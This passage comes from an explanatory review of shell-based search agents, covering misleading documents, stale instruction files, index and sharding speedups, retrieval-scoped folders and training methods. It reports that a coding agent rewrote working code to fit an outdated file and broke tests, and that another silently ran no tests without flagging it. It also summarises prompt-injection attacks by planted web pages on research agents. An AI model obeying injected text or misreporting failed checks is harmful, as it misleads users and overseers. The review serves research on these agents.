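| Requirement to cite at least two underlying records | 64 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 |
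| False claim in an official audit report | 12 |
| A report that states the true answer replaces one set of records | 63 |
| All the records in the model's context, with no search needed | 91 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records. The two most effective instructions describe the trap almost exactly, so they would probably help less with other kinds of false document. The test also can't measure the downside of distrusting summaries, because every summary the researchers added in the main test was false. In ordinary files, many summaries are accurate, and checking each one against the underlying records takes time.

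A grep agent might do better on some of these tasks, because it can search for a supplier's code and list every record that contains it. But it would also find the false review easily, since the review probably uses the same words as the question. *DRNoise* tested BM25, another form of keyword search. With BM25, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks before the researchers added the false documents. After they added them, it switched to the false answer in all 23.

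### When project instructions are out of date

Coding agents can notice that two sources conflict and still follow the outdated one. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that contradicted the code. In one, the file had a rule to report messages with `print`, but the code used `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

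The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code in such conflicts and report each one. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

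The instruction file was the outdated source in every project. In real projects, the file may contain a new rule that nobody has applied to the old code yet, and the added sentence would then favour the wrong source. Having the agent report the conflict is useful whichever source is outdated, and the Git history may show which one changed last.

Some outdated instructions fail without an obvious conflict. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave Claude Code an outdated command for running a project's tests. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and the agent never flagged this as an error. Every run that used the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`, so the shell reported success.

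### Hostile text in files

Files and web pages can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called prompt injection. This is one reason developers train models to give tool output less authority than a user's request. An agent that searches files from unknown sources should treat their contents as evidence to check, and its harness should limit what its commands can do.

Planted pages can be very effective attacks. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that adds one unreliable website to real search results. The highest attack success rate across 300 test cases was 90.5%, but this figure covers five categories of risk, not only hidden instructions. The survey also cites evidence that agents often disregard a single planted page when they keep searching, but that attacks work much better when the attacker can add a page to the results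 of every query.

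## Searching large collections

grep has no index to consult, so searching a whole collection normally means reading all of it. As the collection grows, each search takes longer, which costs machine time. More documents also match by chance, so the model needs more turns to find the right one. Faster hardware helps only with the scanning time, and better search patterns help mainly with the chance matches.

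### The two costs

Scanning time is roughly the amount of text divided by the machine's read speed. At 2 GB per second, a search of 4 GB takes 2 seconds and a search of 40 GB takes 20. An agent that runs 35 such searches on a question waits 70 seconds with the smaller collection and nearly 12 minutes with the larger one. If the harness stops every command after 30 seconds, a full search of more than 60 GB cannot finish at that speed.

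The number of documents is a poor guide to how much text grep has to scan. The 21 million Wikipedia passages contain about 2.1 billion words, and the 100,195 documents of BrowseComp-Plus contain about 520 million. Wikipedia therefore has 210 times as many entries but only four times as much text.

The number of chance matches also grows with the collection. A pattern that matches 0.1% of unrelated documents returns about 100 of them from a collection of 100,000, and 1,000 from a collection of a million. Requiring another word that appears independently in 1% of unrelated documents would keep the number of chance matches about the same if the collection grew a hundredfold.

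The agent may not have a word that narrows the search, or adding one may rule out the right document, and it takes several turns to find this out. In a large collection, `head` is also more likely to cut off the relevant line.

### Tests with added documents

Li and colleagues tested the Claude Code version of DCI on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, then enlarged the collection with pages from FineWeb, a dataset of general web text. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. Time and cost per question more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, the agent averaged 122.4 calls and scored 37.5%, and 20 runs stopped after using up their tool budget.

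A score of 37.5% is impossible on 100 one-point questions. It is exactly 30 out of 80, so the researchers may have left out the 20 runs that hit the limit. If so, counting those runs as failures would lower the score to 30%. The 13.6-point drop isn't a whole number either, so the result at 200,000 documents may have a similar problem. The decline is still too large for rounding or sampling error to explain.

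Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give figures in *DR-DCI* that help separate the two costs. They ran DCI-Agent-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions and stopped any command that took more than 30 seconds. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Documents | Correct out of 100 | Tool calls per question | Calls that failed | Calls that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67 | 58.8 | 1.6% | 58 |
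| 200,000 | 66 | 51.8 | 35.9% | 33 |
| 400,000 | 32 | 79.9 | 45.7% | 43 |
| 800,000 | 29 | 81.9 | 54.7% | 37 |

The agent made 39% more calls at 800,000 documents than at 100,000, but far fewer of them worked. Slow scans clearly caused much of the loss of accuracy, but not all of it. The agent did almost as well with 33 working calls at 200,000 documents as with 58 at 100,000, then lost half its accuracy at 400,000, even though 43 calls worked. Chance matches are another likely cause, since even a search that finishes returns more irrelevant lines from a larger collection.

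Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, ran the same agent and model on a MacBook Air, with up to four questions at a time and a 90-minute limit for each. When the collection grew to a million documents, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, and the number of runs that timed out rose from 7 to 33. The agent also ran fewer shell commands, an average of 70 instead of 119, because it spent so much of its time waiting.

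The agent therefore answered 60 of the 67 questions it had time to finish, or 90%. At the original size it had answered 71 of 93, or 76%. The questions it finished were probably easier, so the 90% overstates its performance, but waiting still seems to have hurt the results more than chance matches did. The score is twice what Lu and colleagues found with 800,000 documents. The questions and machines differed, but the 30-second limit could plausibly explain the gap. A slow search returns nothing under a short limit, and an agent may conclude that the text isn't there.

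All three tests probably understate the problem of chance matches in a real collection of this size. A random web page seldom resembles the answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question, but a company that collects ten times as many contracts gets ten times as many documents that look like the right one.

### Skipping passages that cannot match

Salemi and colleagues developed two ways to speed up the searches of GrepSeek, the agent they trained to search Wikipedia. One of them, Pruned Adaptive Command Execution (PACE), works out which passages could match and reads only those. It needs two structures, which a program builds once for the whole collection:

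- A **posting list** for each term (a run of letters or digits) records which passages contain it.
- A **suffix array** lists every ending of every term in alphabetical order, so that a search for part of a term can find the whole term.

Consider a collection of five very short passages:

1. London Marathon, 2016
2. Rio Olympics, 2016
3. LONDON BUS B16
4. Great Fire of London, 1666
5. Paris Games, 1924

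The agent runs `rg -F "16" corpus.jsonl | rg -F "London"`. Posting lists alone are not enough, because no passage has "16" as a separate term. ripgrep matches inside words and numbers, so the search must also find "2016". The suffix array for this collection begins as follows:

| Suffix | Term it comes from | Posting list |
|---|---|---|
| 016 | 2016 | 1, 2 |
| **16** | 2016 | 1, 2 |
| **16** | b16 | 3 |
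| **16**66 | 1666 | 4 |
| 1924 | 1924 | 5 |
| 2016 | 2016 | 1, 2 |

All suffixes that begin with "16" are next to one another. PACE finds the start and end of this block with two binary searches, each of which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be checked. Even with 250 million suffixes, a binary search takes only about 28 steps. The rest of the search goes like this:

1. The block contains the terms "2016", "b16" and "1666". Together, their posting lists give passages 1, 2, 3 and 4.
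2. The same method finds "london" in passages 1, 3 and 4. The structures ignore capitals.
3. A match must contain both strings, so PACE keeps the passages that appear in both results: 1, 3 and 4.
4. It reads these three passages from the original file, in their original order, and applies the agent's own filters. Passage 3 drops out because `rg -F "London"` does not match "LONDON". The output is passages 1 and 4.

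PACE uses the posting lists only to rule out passages, and the agent's command still determines which ones match. PACE can therefore read a few unnecessary passages, but it should never miss a match. The passages must stay in their original order because a later `head` would otherwise print different lines.

PACE starts with the rarest string and stops consulting posting lists once reading the remaining passages would be quicker. If one of the strings isn't in any term, it can report an empty result immediately, without the full scan that ordinary grep would need.

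The drawback is that PACE needs an index. It uses posting lists like those in a BM25 retriever, but without the ranking. Building them for Wikipedia took about 21 minutes, and they would need rebuilding, or at least updating, whenever the passages changed.

### Splitting the collection

The other method, Sharded-Parallel Corpus Search, still reads everything but divides the work. A program cuts the collection into pieces, called shards, without splitting any line. Separate processes then run the agent's command on all the shards at once, and the program combines their results according to how the command ends:

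- For an ordinary search, it joins the outputs in the order of the shards.
- For `head -n 8`, it takes up to eight lines from each shard, joins them in order and keeps the first eight.
- For `wc -l`, it adds up the counts.
- For `sort` followed by `head`, it merges the sorted lists and keeps the top lines.

Suppose three shards have 2, 9 and 4 matching lines. For `head -n 8`, the program takes up to eight lines from each shard, which gives 2, 8 and 4. It joins them in order and keeps the first eight, two from the first shard and six from the second. A single search would have printed the same eight lines.

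Salemi and colleagues designed both methods to give exactly the same output as an ordinary search. As described, however, the sorting rule can return too few lines when `uniq` removes duplicates before `head`. If every shard returns only its first eight sorted lines and all of them are identical, `uniq` leaves one line, even if the shards contain other matches. The trained agent mostly uses `rg` and `head`, so this would rarely affect it.

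Both methods made searches of the 21 million passages much faster:

| Method | Average search time | Preparation | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary scan | 5.39 s | None | None |
| 32 shards | 0.71 s | About 1 minute | None |
| PACE, without shards | 0.07 s | About 21 minutes | 2.8 GB |

With 32 shards, the search was 7.6 times as fast rather than 32 times, because the processes share the same memory and the program has to merge their results. PACE was 77 times as fast as an ordinary scan. The difference matters less to someone waiting for an answer, because the model's own work took nearly 8 seconds in both cases. A whole question took 8.67 seconds on average with shards and 7.93 with PACE.

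Even the ordinary scan was quick compared with searches in other tests. The engine keeps the text in memory when it fits, which avoids slow disk reads. In the logs that Lu and colleagues recovered from earlier DCI runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the median tool call took 12.4 seconds, although that collection has only a quarter as much text. One call in twenty took more than 167 seconds, and the longest took almost seven hours. The machines and file layouts differed, so some of the slowness that researchers attribute to shell search may come from how they stored the files.

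Some commands gain nothing from these methods and fall back to an ordinary scan:

| Command | Method that cannot speed it up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rg -v "London"` on its own | PACE | It asks for passages without the word, so there is no string to look up |
| A search for a very common string | PACE | Too many passages could match |
| `rg -n` | Sharding | Line numbers would start again in each shard |
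| `rg -c` | Sharding | Each shard would print its own count |
| `rg -A`, `-B` or `-C` | Sharding | The neighbouring lines may be in another shard |
| A pipeline that doesn't begin with `rg` or `grep` | Both | The engine accelerates only searches |
| A pipeline with a step that the engine doesn't recognise | Both | The result might differ from an ordinary search |

GrepSeek's agent seldom needs the options that block sharding, because each line holds a complete passage. Agents that search ordinary files use these options routinely. DCI-Agent-Lite's searches, for example, typically begin with `rg -n`. Sharding also speeds up their searches less, because ripgrep already uses several threads when it searches a folder of many files.

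### Searching a smaller folder

RISE and DR-DCI combine a retriever with the shell. The retriever selects documents from the full collection and puts them in a working folder, and the agent can grep only that folder. This limits how long each scan takes and removes most of the documents that would match by chance.

Zhuang and colleagues built RISE (Retrieving Interaction Space), in which the agent calls a `search` tool with one or more queries. BM25 finds the 1,000 best documents for each query, and the harness adds them to a folder as hard links, which are extra names for existing files and take almost no time to create. The agent sees a preview of the top ten for each query but can search the full set with `rg`. Documents stay in the folder, so the agent can search results from different queries together.

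The size of the folder had little effect on accuracy. With GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy was 75% with about 1,300 files (100 documents taken per query), 77% with 9,100 files (1,000 per query) and 75% with 45,600 files (10,000 per query).

RISE also adds a table of contents to each document. GPT-5.4 nano reads the document in advance and proposes sections, each with the exact words that begin it. A program checks that those words occur in the text, inserts a heading there and lists the section's line numbers at the top of the document. In one trajectory, the question described people thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The table of contents listed that section at lines 259 to 265, so the agent could go straight to those lines.

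This preparation costs about $0.0014 per document, or $140 for BrowseComp-Plus. It raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model, but with only 100 questions, a gain that small could be due to chance. Preparing the 900,000 documents added for the larger test would have cost about $1,260. Zhuang and colleagues did not do this, so their results for a million documents come from RISE-BM25, a version without tables of contents.

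At the original size, the main benefit of RISE was its lower cost. With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE and DCI both scored 78%, but RISE cost $0.28 per question and DCI cost $1.10. With GPT-5.4 nano, DCI scored slightly higher, 71% to 68%. RISE had a large lead only with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 78% to 60%. In that comparison, 18 of the DCI runs ran out of time.

DR-DCI, from Lu and colleagues, works similarly but lets the agent decide how many documents to fetch. Its `pull` tool takes a query and a number, usually between 300 and 600, fetches that many documents, adds those not already in the folder, and lists the best new ones in order. The agent can pull again when it finds a new clue or gets stuck, and typically ends up with about 1,000 documents after three or four pulls.

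On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, DR-DCI scored 71.2% with GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 62.9% for DCI. The 8.3-point gap is well beyond sampling error for this many questions. The total cost fell from $88 to $35, and the average time per question fell from 52 minutes to 2.5 minutes. The DCI figures come from the earlier runs, so a different machine may account for part of the time difference.

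Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using 100 questions:

| Version | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82 |
| All documents pulled at the start | 79 |
| List of new documents in the wrong order | 76 |
| No list of new documents | 72 |
| No searching across several documents at once | 40 |

Only the last row differs from the full system by far more than chance would explain. Without grep across the folder, the agent made 20.5 pulls per question, up from 3.5, and still failed on more than half of the questions. A ranked list and a file reader evidently could not replace searching the folder. Pulling everything at the start lowered accuracy only slightly but more than doubled the number of tool calls.

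An agent can fail even when it has a good folder. In 49 of the 830 runs, the agent reported low confidence and said it lacked the evidence, and all 49 answers were wrong. Lu and colleagues gave each of these folders to a new agent that had not seen the previous attempt. It answered 17 of the 49 questions correctly, which raised the overall score to 73.3%. The folders for those 17 questions presumably already contained the evidence.

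DR-DCI's accuracy declined slowly as the collection grew:

| Documents | DR-DCI | DCI | BM25 search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80 | 67 | 38 |
| 200,000 | 77 | 66 | 48 |
| 400,000 | 74 | 32 | 48 |
| 800,000 | 72 | 29 | 53 |
| 10 million | 70 | Not measured | 53 |

The folder averaged at most about 1,400 documents, so the agent's commands took about 26 seconds per question in total, no longer for a collection of 10 million documents than for one of 100,000.

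Surprisingly, the agent that could only search with BM25 improved as the researchers added irrelevant documents. When the collection grew to a million documents, RISE-BM25 also improved, from 77% to 81% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 75% to 83% with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the new pages changed BM25's word weights. This is plausible because BrowseComp-Plus gets its distractors in a way that makes words from the questions unusually common in its collection. Adding ordinary web pages makes those words rarer overall, which raises their weight. Some of the new pages may also contain useful evidence that nobody has labelled.

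A working folder is less clearly useful for simpler questions. Lu and colleagues tested DR-DCI on 20 million Wikipedia passages, each in its own file, and it averaged 63.0% over six benchmarks. They compared it with several retrieval agents but not with DCI. In Li and colleagues' tests, DCI averaged 68.0% on the same benchmarks with the same model. Most of these scores come from samples of 50 questions and the file layouts differed, so DCI may not be better, but there is no sign that DR-DCI improves on it here.

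### Searching the best files first

*A New Role for Relevance* uses a retriever to decide the order in which ripgrep reads the files. Its agent, RARG (Relevance-Aware RipGrep Search Agent), starts by sending the question to a tool called `embed_recall`. An embedding model ranks the collection, and the tool writes the paths of the top 10,000 documents to a text file, called a scope file. The agent then searches them with a command such as:

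`cat /tmp/scope_1.txt | xargs -d '\n' rg -j1 "scoreboard"`

The option `-d '\n'` makes `xargs` treat each line as one file name, even if it contains spaces or apostrophes. The harness adds `-j1`, which makes ripgrep read the files one at a time in ranked order. Because the most likely files come first, the harness can stop after 30 matches, which also limits scanning time.

Two further versions add to this:

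- **RARG+** also shows the agent ten paragraphs from the top documents, chosen for their similarity to the query. They may contain a name or phrase to search for.
- **RARG++** collects up to 500 matches, ranks them with the embedding model and shows the best 30. A useful line can then reach the agent even if its document ranked low.

RARG++ ranks the matches with a query that joins the query used to create the scope file to the words in the agent's pattern, so the ranking reflects both the overall question and the current search. The researchers also tried having the model write the ranking query itself with every search, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the extra task disrupted the way the model had learned to use the shell, though they did not test this.

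The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 mini on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and the original collection:

| System | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| DCI | 78% | 99.1 |
| RISE | 78% | 28.7 |
| RARG | 80% | 29.8 |
| RARG+ | 81% | 29.6 |
| RARG++ | 84% | 23.9 |
| RARG++ with queries written by the model | 75% | 17.8 |

The drop in tool calls from 99.1 to 23.9 overstates how much time and computation RARG++ saves. Each search may include ranking 500 matches with an embedding model, which ran on a separate graphics processor, and reading files one at a time is slower than reading them in parallel. The researchers acknowledge the extra delay but do not report how long it takes to answer a question.

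The differences in accuracy are much less certain. If RARG++ and DCI had answered separate samples of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the 6-point gap would run from about −5 to 17 points. They answered the same questions, but the gap is still significant at the 5% level only if RARG++ solved every question that DCI solved and six more. The 9-point drop with model-written queries could also be due to chance if the two versions often differed in which questions they solved.

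Repeated tests of the same agent vary by about as much. DCI-Agent-Lite scored 77% on 100 questions in a test by Li and colleagues, 71% in one by Zhuang and colleagues and 67% in one by Lu and colleagues. All three tests used GPT-5.4 nano, the original collection and the same setting for clearing old outputs. The researchers took the DCI and RISE scores in the table above from Zhuang and colleagues' paper instead of running new tests, so the machines and other details may have differed.

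RARG++ also came first with two other models, which is the most encouraging sign for it. It scored 79% with GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 71% for DCI, and 91% with the full GPT-5.4, compared with 82% for RISE. Eight of RISE's failures with the full GPT-5.4 were runs that reached the limit of 100 model calls without an answer.

Ranking the matches may not suit every task. The BRIGHT benchmark asks for a ranked list of all relevant documents. On four of its subjects, RARG++ scored 50.6 out of 100 for the quality of its top ten documents, below plain RARG (51.8) and RARG+ (53.4). Showing only the strongest matches helps an agent reach one answer quickly, but it can hide other relevant documents.

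The researchers then added 900,000 long educational web pages. RARG++ fell from 84% to 79%, RARG and RARG+ both fell to 78%, and RISE-BM25 fell from 77% to 69%. This test isolates the effect of chance matches fairly well, because RARG still searched no more than 10,000 files at a time. The scope files still contained at least 95% of the gold documents on average, about as many as before. But the agent's searches matched far fewer gold documents, because chance matches in the long pages filled the output. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the agent apparently accepted weaker evidence instead of searching longer.

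RARG++'s 10-point lead over RISE-BM25 is uncertain. It would be statistically significant if one system was right and the other wrong on no more than 20 of the 100 questions, but the paper does not report that number. A larger problem is that Zhuang and colleagues measured 81% for RISE-BM25 with the same model and a million documents, above RARG++'s 79%. Both groups added 900,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, but the RARG researchers chose long ones. Which system does better on a larger collection may therefore depend on the pages added to it.

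## Training models to search with shell commands

Large general-purpose models can search with a shell after a short prompt, but running one for dozens of turns is expensive. Several groups have therefore trained smaller models to do this, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

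### Why GrepSeek needed examples first

Salemi and colleagues first tried to train GrepSeek, their nine-billion-parameter Wikipedia searcher, with reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote ineffective commands, some so broad that they returned huge parts of the collection, and all of that text went into the trajectory. Training became unstable and often ran out of memory and crashed, even on machines with 1,024 GB of RAM.

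A model that floods its context also learns little from reinforcement learning. If all its attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward, so the model can't learn which commands were better. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 10,000 example trajectories before starting reinforcement learning. Half of the questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions take two steps to answer.

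### Building the examples backwards

A model that is given the answer to a question can easily find a passage containing it, but only by searching for the answer itself, which an agent in normal use cannot do. To avoid such searches, Salemi and colleagues split the work between a tutor, which is given the answer, and a planner, which is not. Both are copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions.

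Those instructions include a two-step example, which asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The answer is Delhi. The process would go as follows:

1. The tutor splits the question in two: which hotel company the family is part of, and where that company has its head office.
2. It starts with the second part. Its command is `rg -F 'Oberoi Group' corpus.jsonl | rg -F 'head office' | head -n 3`, which may not include "Delhi". The tutor then checks that the output supports Delhi as the answer. If it doesn't, the tutor can try other commands, up to a limit of five attempts.
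3. The tutor takes the company's name, the Oberoi Group, from the passage. This is the answer to the first part, so the next command may not include it.
4. For the first part, the tutor searches for "Oberoi family" together with "hotel". The output says that the family is the main shareholder in the Oberoi Group's parent company.
5. A program puts the two searches in forward order. The planner, which sees only the question and any earlier output, drafts the reasoning for each step. The tutor rewrites that reasoning so that it leads to the command that worked.
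6. The planner reads both outputs and writes the final answer.

The forward reasoning can still reveal something the agent should not know yet. For example, the reasoning before the first search should not mention the Oberoi Group, because the question names only the family, but it can say that a passage about the family probably mentions hotels.

A filter then removes bad examples. The planner's answer must share at least one word with the correct answer. The tutor also rejects a trajectory if its reasoning or commands use facts that the agent has not seen, if the agent gives an answer and then keeps searching, or if no output supports the answer. It rejects doubtful cases too.

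The filter lets some unnecessary searches through. In one published example, the question is which country contains both Fetteresso Castle and Cowie Castle. The first search shows that both are in Scotland, but the agent runs two more. In another, the agent writes that it seems to have identified the right actress and then searches again for one of her characters. The tutor fixes the chain of searches in advance, so it has to make up a reason for each one even when the planner could already answer.

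### The reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for an attempt is

R = φ × F1,

where φ is 1 if the attempt has the required format and 0 if it does not. F1 combines precision p, the share of words in the agent's answer that are correct, with recall r, the share of words in the correct answer that the agent gave:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts.

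The model makes five attempts at each question. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other four by calculating its advantage:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε).

Here μ is the mean reward of the five attempts, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Five invented attempts at the Oberoi question show how this works:

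| Attempt | Format | F1 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delhi" after two searches | Valid | 1 | 1 | +1.12 |
| "Delhi" after four searches | Valid | 1 | 1 | +1.12 |
| "New Delhi, India" | Valid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Mumbai" | Valid | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |
| "Delhi", with text outside the required tags | Invalid | 1 | 0 | −1.12 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.447. Training makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely. It does neither for the third, although most people would accept its answer, so the reward favours short answers. The reward does not penalize extra searches. It also does not depend on the evidence, so an answer from memory gets the same reward as one the agent found in the files.

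Training lasted 200 steps of 256 questions each, or 256,000 attempts in total, and took about four days on four A100 graphics processors.

### Results

Salemi and colleagues compared GrepSeek with several agents that search an index. The strongest was Search-R1, which they trained from the same base model with the same reward method but gave a retriever instead of a shell. The table shows the version with Qwen3 embeddings, which had the best average. Scores are F1, except on BrowseComp-Plus, where they are the share of correct answers.

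| Benchmark | Search-R1 | GrepSeek | GrepSeek without reinforcement learning | GrepSeek without starting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.522 | 0.388 | 0.290 |
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| PopQA | 0.510 | 0.486 | 0.390 | 0.316 |
| HotpotQA | 0.559 | 0.623 | 0.474 | 0.371 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.430 | 0.518 | 0.296 | 0.184 |
| MuSiQue | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
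| Bamboogle | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.423 | 0.354 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.194 | 0.342 | 0.225 | 0.399 |
| **Average** | **0.495** | **0.523** | **0.380** | **0.324** |

GrepSeek had the best score on five of the eight benchmarks, and its lead was statistically significant on all but MuSiQue. It did significantly worse on PopQA, where exact matching can fail because of spelling differences. The training questions came only from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the 8.8-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA suggests that the skill carries over to questions from other datasets.

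GrepSeek's lead in the average depends heavily on BrowseComp-Plus. Without that benchmark, GrepSeek averages 0.548 and Search-R1 0.537. Search-R1 also did better on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 (0.266) than with embeddings. Overall, GrepSeek is clearly better on some multi-step questions and about equal elsewhere.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a four-billion-parameter model. GrepSeek averaged 0.428, compared with 0.395 for the best version of Search-R1. GrepSeek again led on most of the multi-step benchmarks, but a retriever-based system scored higher on each of the three single-step ones.

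### What each stage taught

Both of GrepSeek's training stages mattered a great deal. With either stage missing, it scored lower than Search-O1, an agent that uses a retriever and has had no search training. Search-O1 averaged 0.437 with the same base model and Qwen3 embeddings. For a model of this size, shell search therefore outperformed this retriever agent only after both stages.

The first 2,000 examples used before reinforcement learning gave most of the benefit, raising the average from 0.324 to 0.469. The average reached 0.491 with 5,000 examples and 0.523 with 10,000. Salemi and colleagues say that the gains begin to level off after 5,000, but the score rose more between 5,000 and 10,000 (3.2 points) than between 2,000 and 5,000 (2.2 points). More than 10,000 examples might well have raised it further.

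The model trained without starting examples was scored using the last version saved before its training collapsed. That version probably had less training than the full model, yet it scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus (39.9% against 34.2%). The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is that the examples teach searches with a few steps and a few lines of output, which suit Wikipedia questions better than BrowseComp-Plus. Salemi and colleagues do not test this.

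The model seems to have learned how to write commands from the examples, since the form of its pipelines hardly changed during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did change how much the model searched and read. The number of commands per question fell, almost entirely in the first 50 steps, perhaps because the model unlearned some of the unnecessary searches in its examples. Token use rose from 4,251 to 6,409 between steps 10 and 200, which the researchers attribute to longer reasoning.

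### Specialist searchers for code

In software engineering, the trained model is usually a subagent that searches the repository for a main agent. It searches in its own context window and returns a short list of files or line numbers. The main agent then writes the fix without the failed searches and irrelevant code in its context.

Agents do a lot of searching that could be handed over. *FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs in which GPT-5.4 worked on bug reports in several programming languages. Reading and searching took up 56% of the turns with tool calls and 46.5% of the tokens.

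In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) describe an early commercial subagent from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. They point out that producing a list of files is well suited to reinforcement learning because the list is easy to score against a correct one. A written summary is harder to score and could mislead the main agent.

SWE-grep takes at most four turns, three for searching and one for the answer, but it can make eight tool calls at once in each turn. Going from four to eight calls per turn let Pan and colleagues cut the turns from six to four with no loss of performance. They report that SWE-grep finds code as well as the leading models of the time and about ten times as fast. Some of that speed comes from specialized hardware, and the test used the company's private data.

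*CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) presents a full training method for a similar agent. The agent has only a terminal and a tool for submitting its answer. Its training data came from about 39,000 bug reports in 128 Python repositories. For each report, the correct answer is the set of files, modules (mainly classes) and functions that the accepted fix changed.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on SWE-bench Verified before and after training:

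| Size of model | Files, before | Files, after | Functions, before | Functions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.3 | 28.2 |
| 4 billion | 49.7 | 68.5 | 13.3 | 36.8 |
| 14 billion | 43.1 | 68.6 | 16.1 | 40.3 |

The two larger models learned by reinforcement learning alone, which had failed for GrepSeek. They could already find some of the right files before training, so they had successes to learn from, and a code repository is much smaller than Wikipedia. The smallest model could do almost nothing at first, so Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 perfect trajectories from the 14-billion-parameter model before starting reinforcement learning. Both cases suggest that a model needs examples to learn from first when it rarely succeeds without them.

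The two larger trained models beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 62.9 for files and 24.0 for functions with the same tools. The smallest beat it only for functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still well ahead at 82.0 and 61.8, but only after the researchers added a reminder to submit an answer before the last turn. Without the reminder, it usually ran out of turns and scored 0.8 for files. A strict turn limit can therefore give a capable model a very low score. *JET* (2026), on agents that answer questions about repositories, uses a harness that forces an answer at the step limit, which avoids this problem.

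As training went on, the 14-billion-parameter model stopped using nearly every command except `rg`, to search, and `sed`, to read selected lines. The four-billion-parameter model also kept using `cat`, `find` and `xargs`. For this task, a full shell seems to add little to a search tool and a file reader.

### Rewards and limits compared

| System | What the reward measures | Tools | Limits during training |
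|---|---|---|---|
| GrepSeek | Words in the answer, if the format is valid | Fourteen shell commands | 6 turns, one command each |
| SWE-grep | Files and lines | Grep, file reader, glob and others | 4 turns, 8 calls each |
| CodeScout | Files, modules and functions | Terminal | 4 or 6 turns, up to 5 calls each |
| FastContext | Files and lines, plus a small bonus for parallel calls and minus a format penalty | Grep, file reader and glob | Fixed maximum number of turns |
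| CodeGrep, final version | Files | Grep, file reader and glob | 4 turns, 8 calls each |

SWE-grep and CodeGrep give precision more weight than recall by using

F0.5 = 1.25pr / (0.25p + r).

Suppose two files are relevant. An agent that returns only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F0.5 of 0.83. An agent that returns both along with two irrelevant files has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F0.5 of 0.56. Both agents have an F1 of 0.67. Pan and colleagues prefer precision because irrelevant code distracts the main agent, which can usually find a missing file with a few more searches.

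A reward based only on files doesn't measure whether the model found the right place within them. The CodeScout models score far lower for functions than for files, so a model can score well on files and still miss many of the right functions. But scoring line numbers only helps if the main agent uses them. *CodeGrep* dropped line numbers from its reward because its main agent's editor didn't use them and many of its training labels had none. The average file score then rose from 0.526 to 0.576.

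These labels also differ in what they count as relevant. CodeScout counts only code that the fix changed, which leaves out files that a programmer has to read but not edit. *CodeGrep* adds files that earlier agents opened and then discussed in their reasoning, if a language model judged them relevant. This covers more of the useful files but can pass on the earlier agents' mistakes.

The evidence on rewarding parallel calls is mixed. Sutawika and colleagues found that performance fell when they tried this, so they only asked for parallel calls in the prompt. Their 4-billion-parameter model often made them, but their 14-billion-parameter model did not. Pan and colleagues saw small models quickly learn to make the maximum number of calls, often by repeating the same search, so they scaled each attempt's advantage by its average number of calls per turn.

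*CodeGrep* compares two ways of adjusting training based on the number of calls per turn. The first lowered the reward for attempts that averaged more than four calls. The second left the reward alone and shrank the advantage of attempts that averaged fewer than four. The model drifted about a third as far from its original behaviour with the second method, and the paper concludes that such adjustments should be applied to the advantage. But the two methods also adjusted different attempts, so the comparison cannot show which change reduced the drift.

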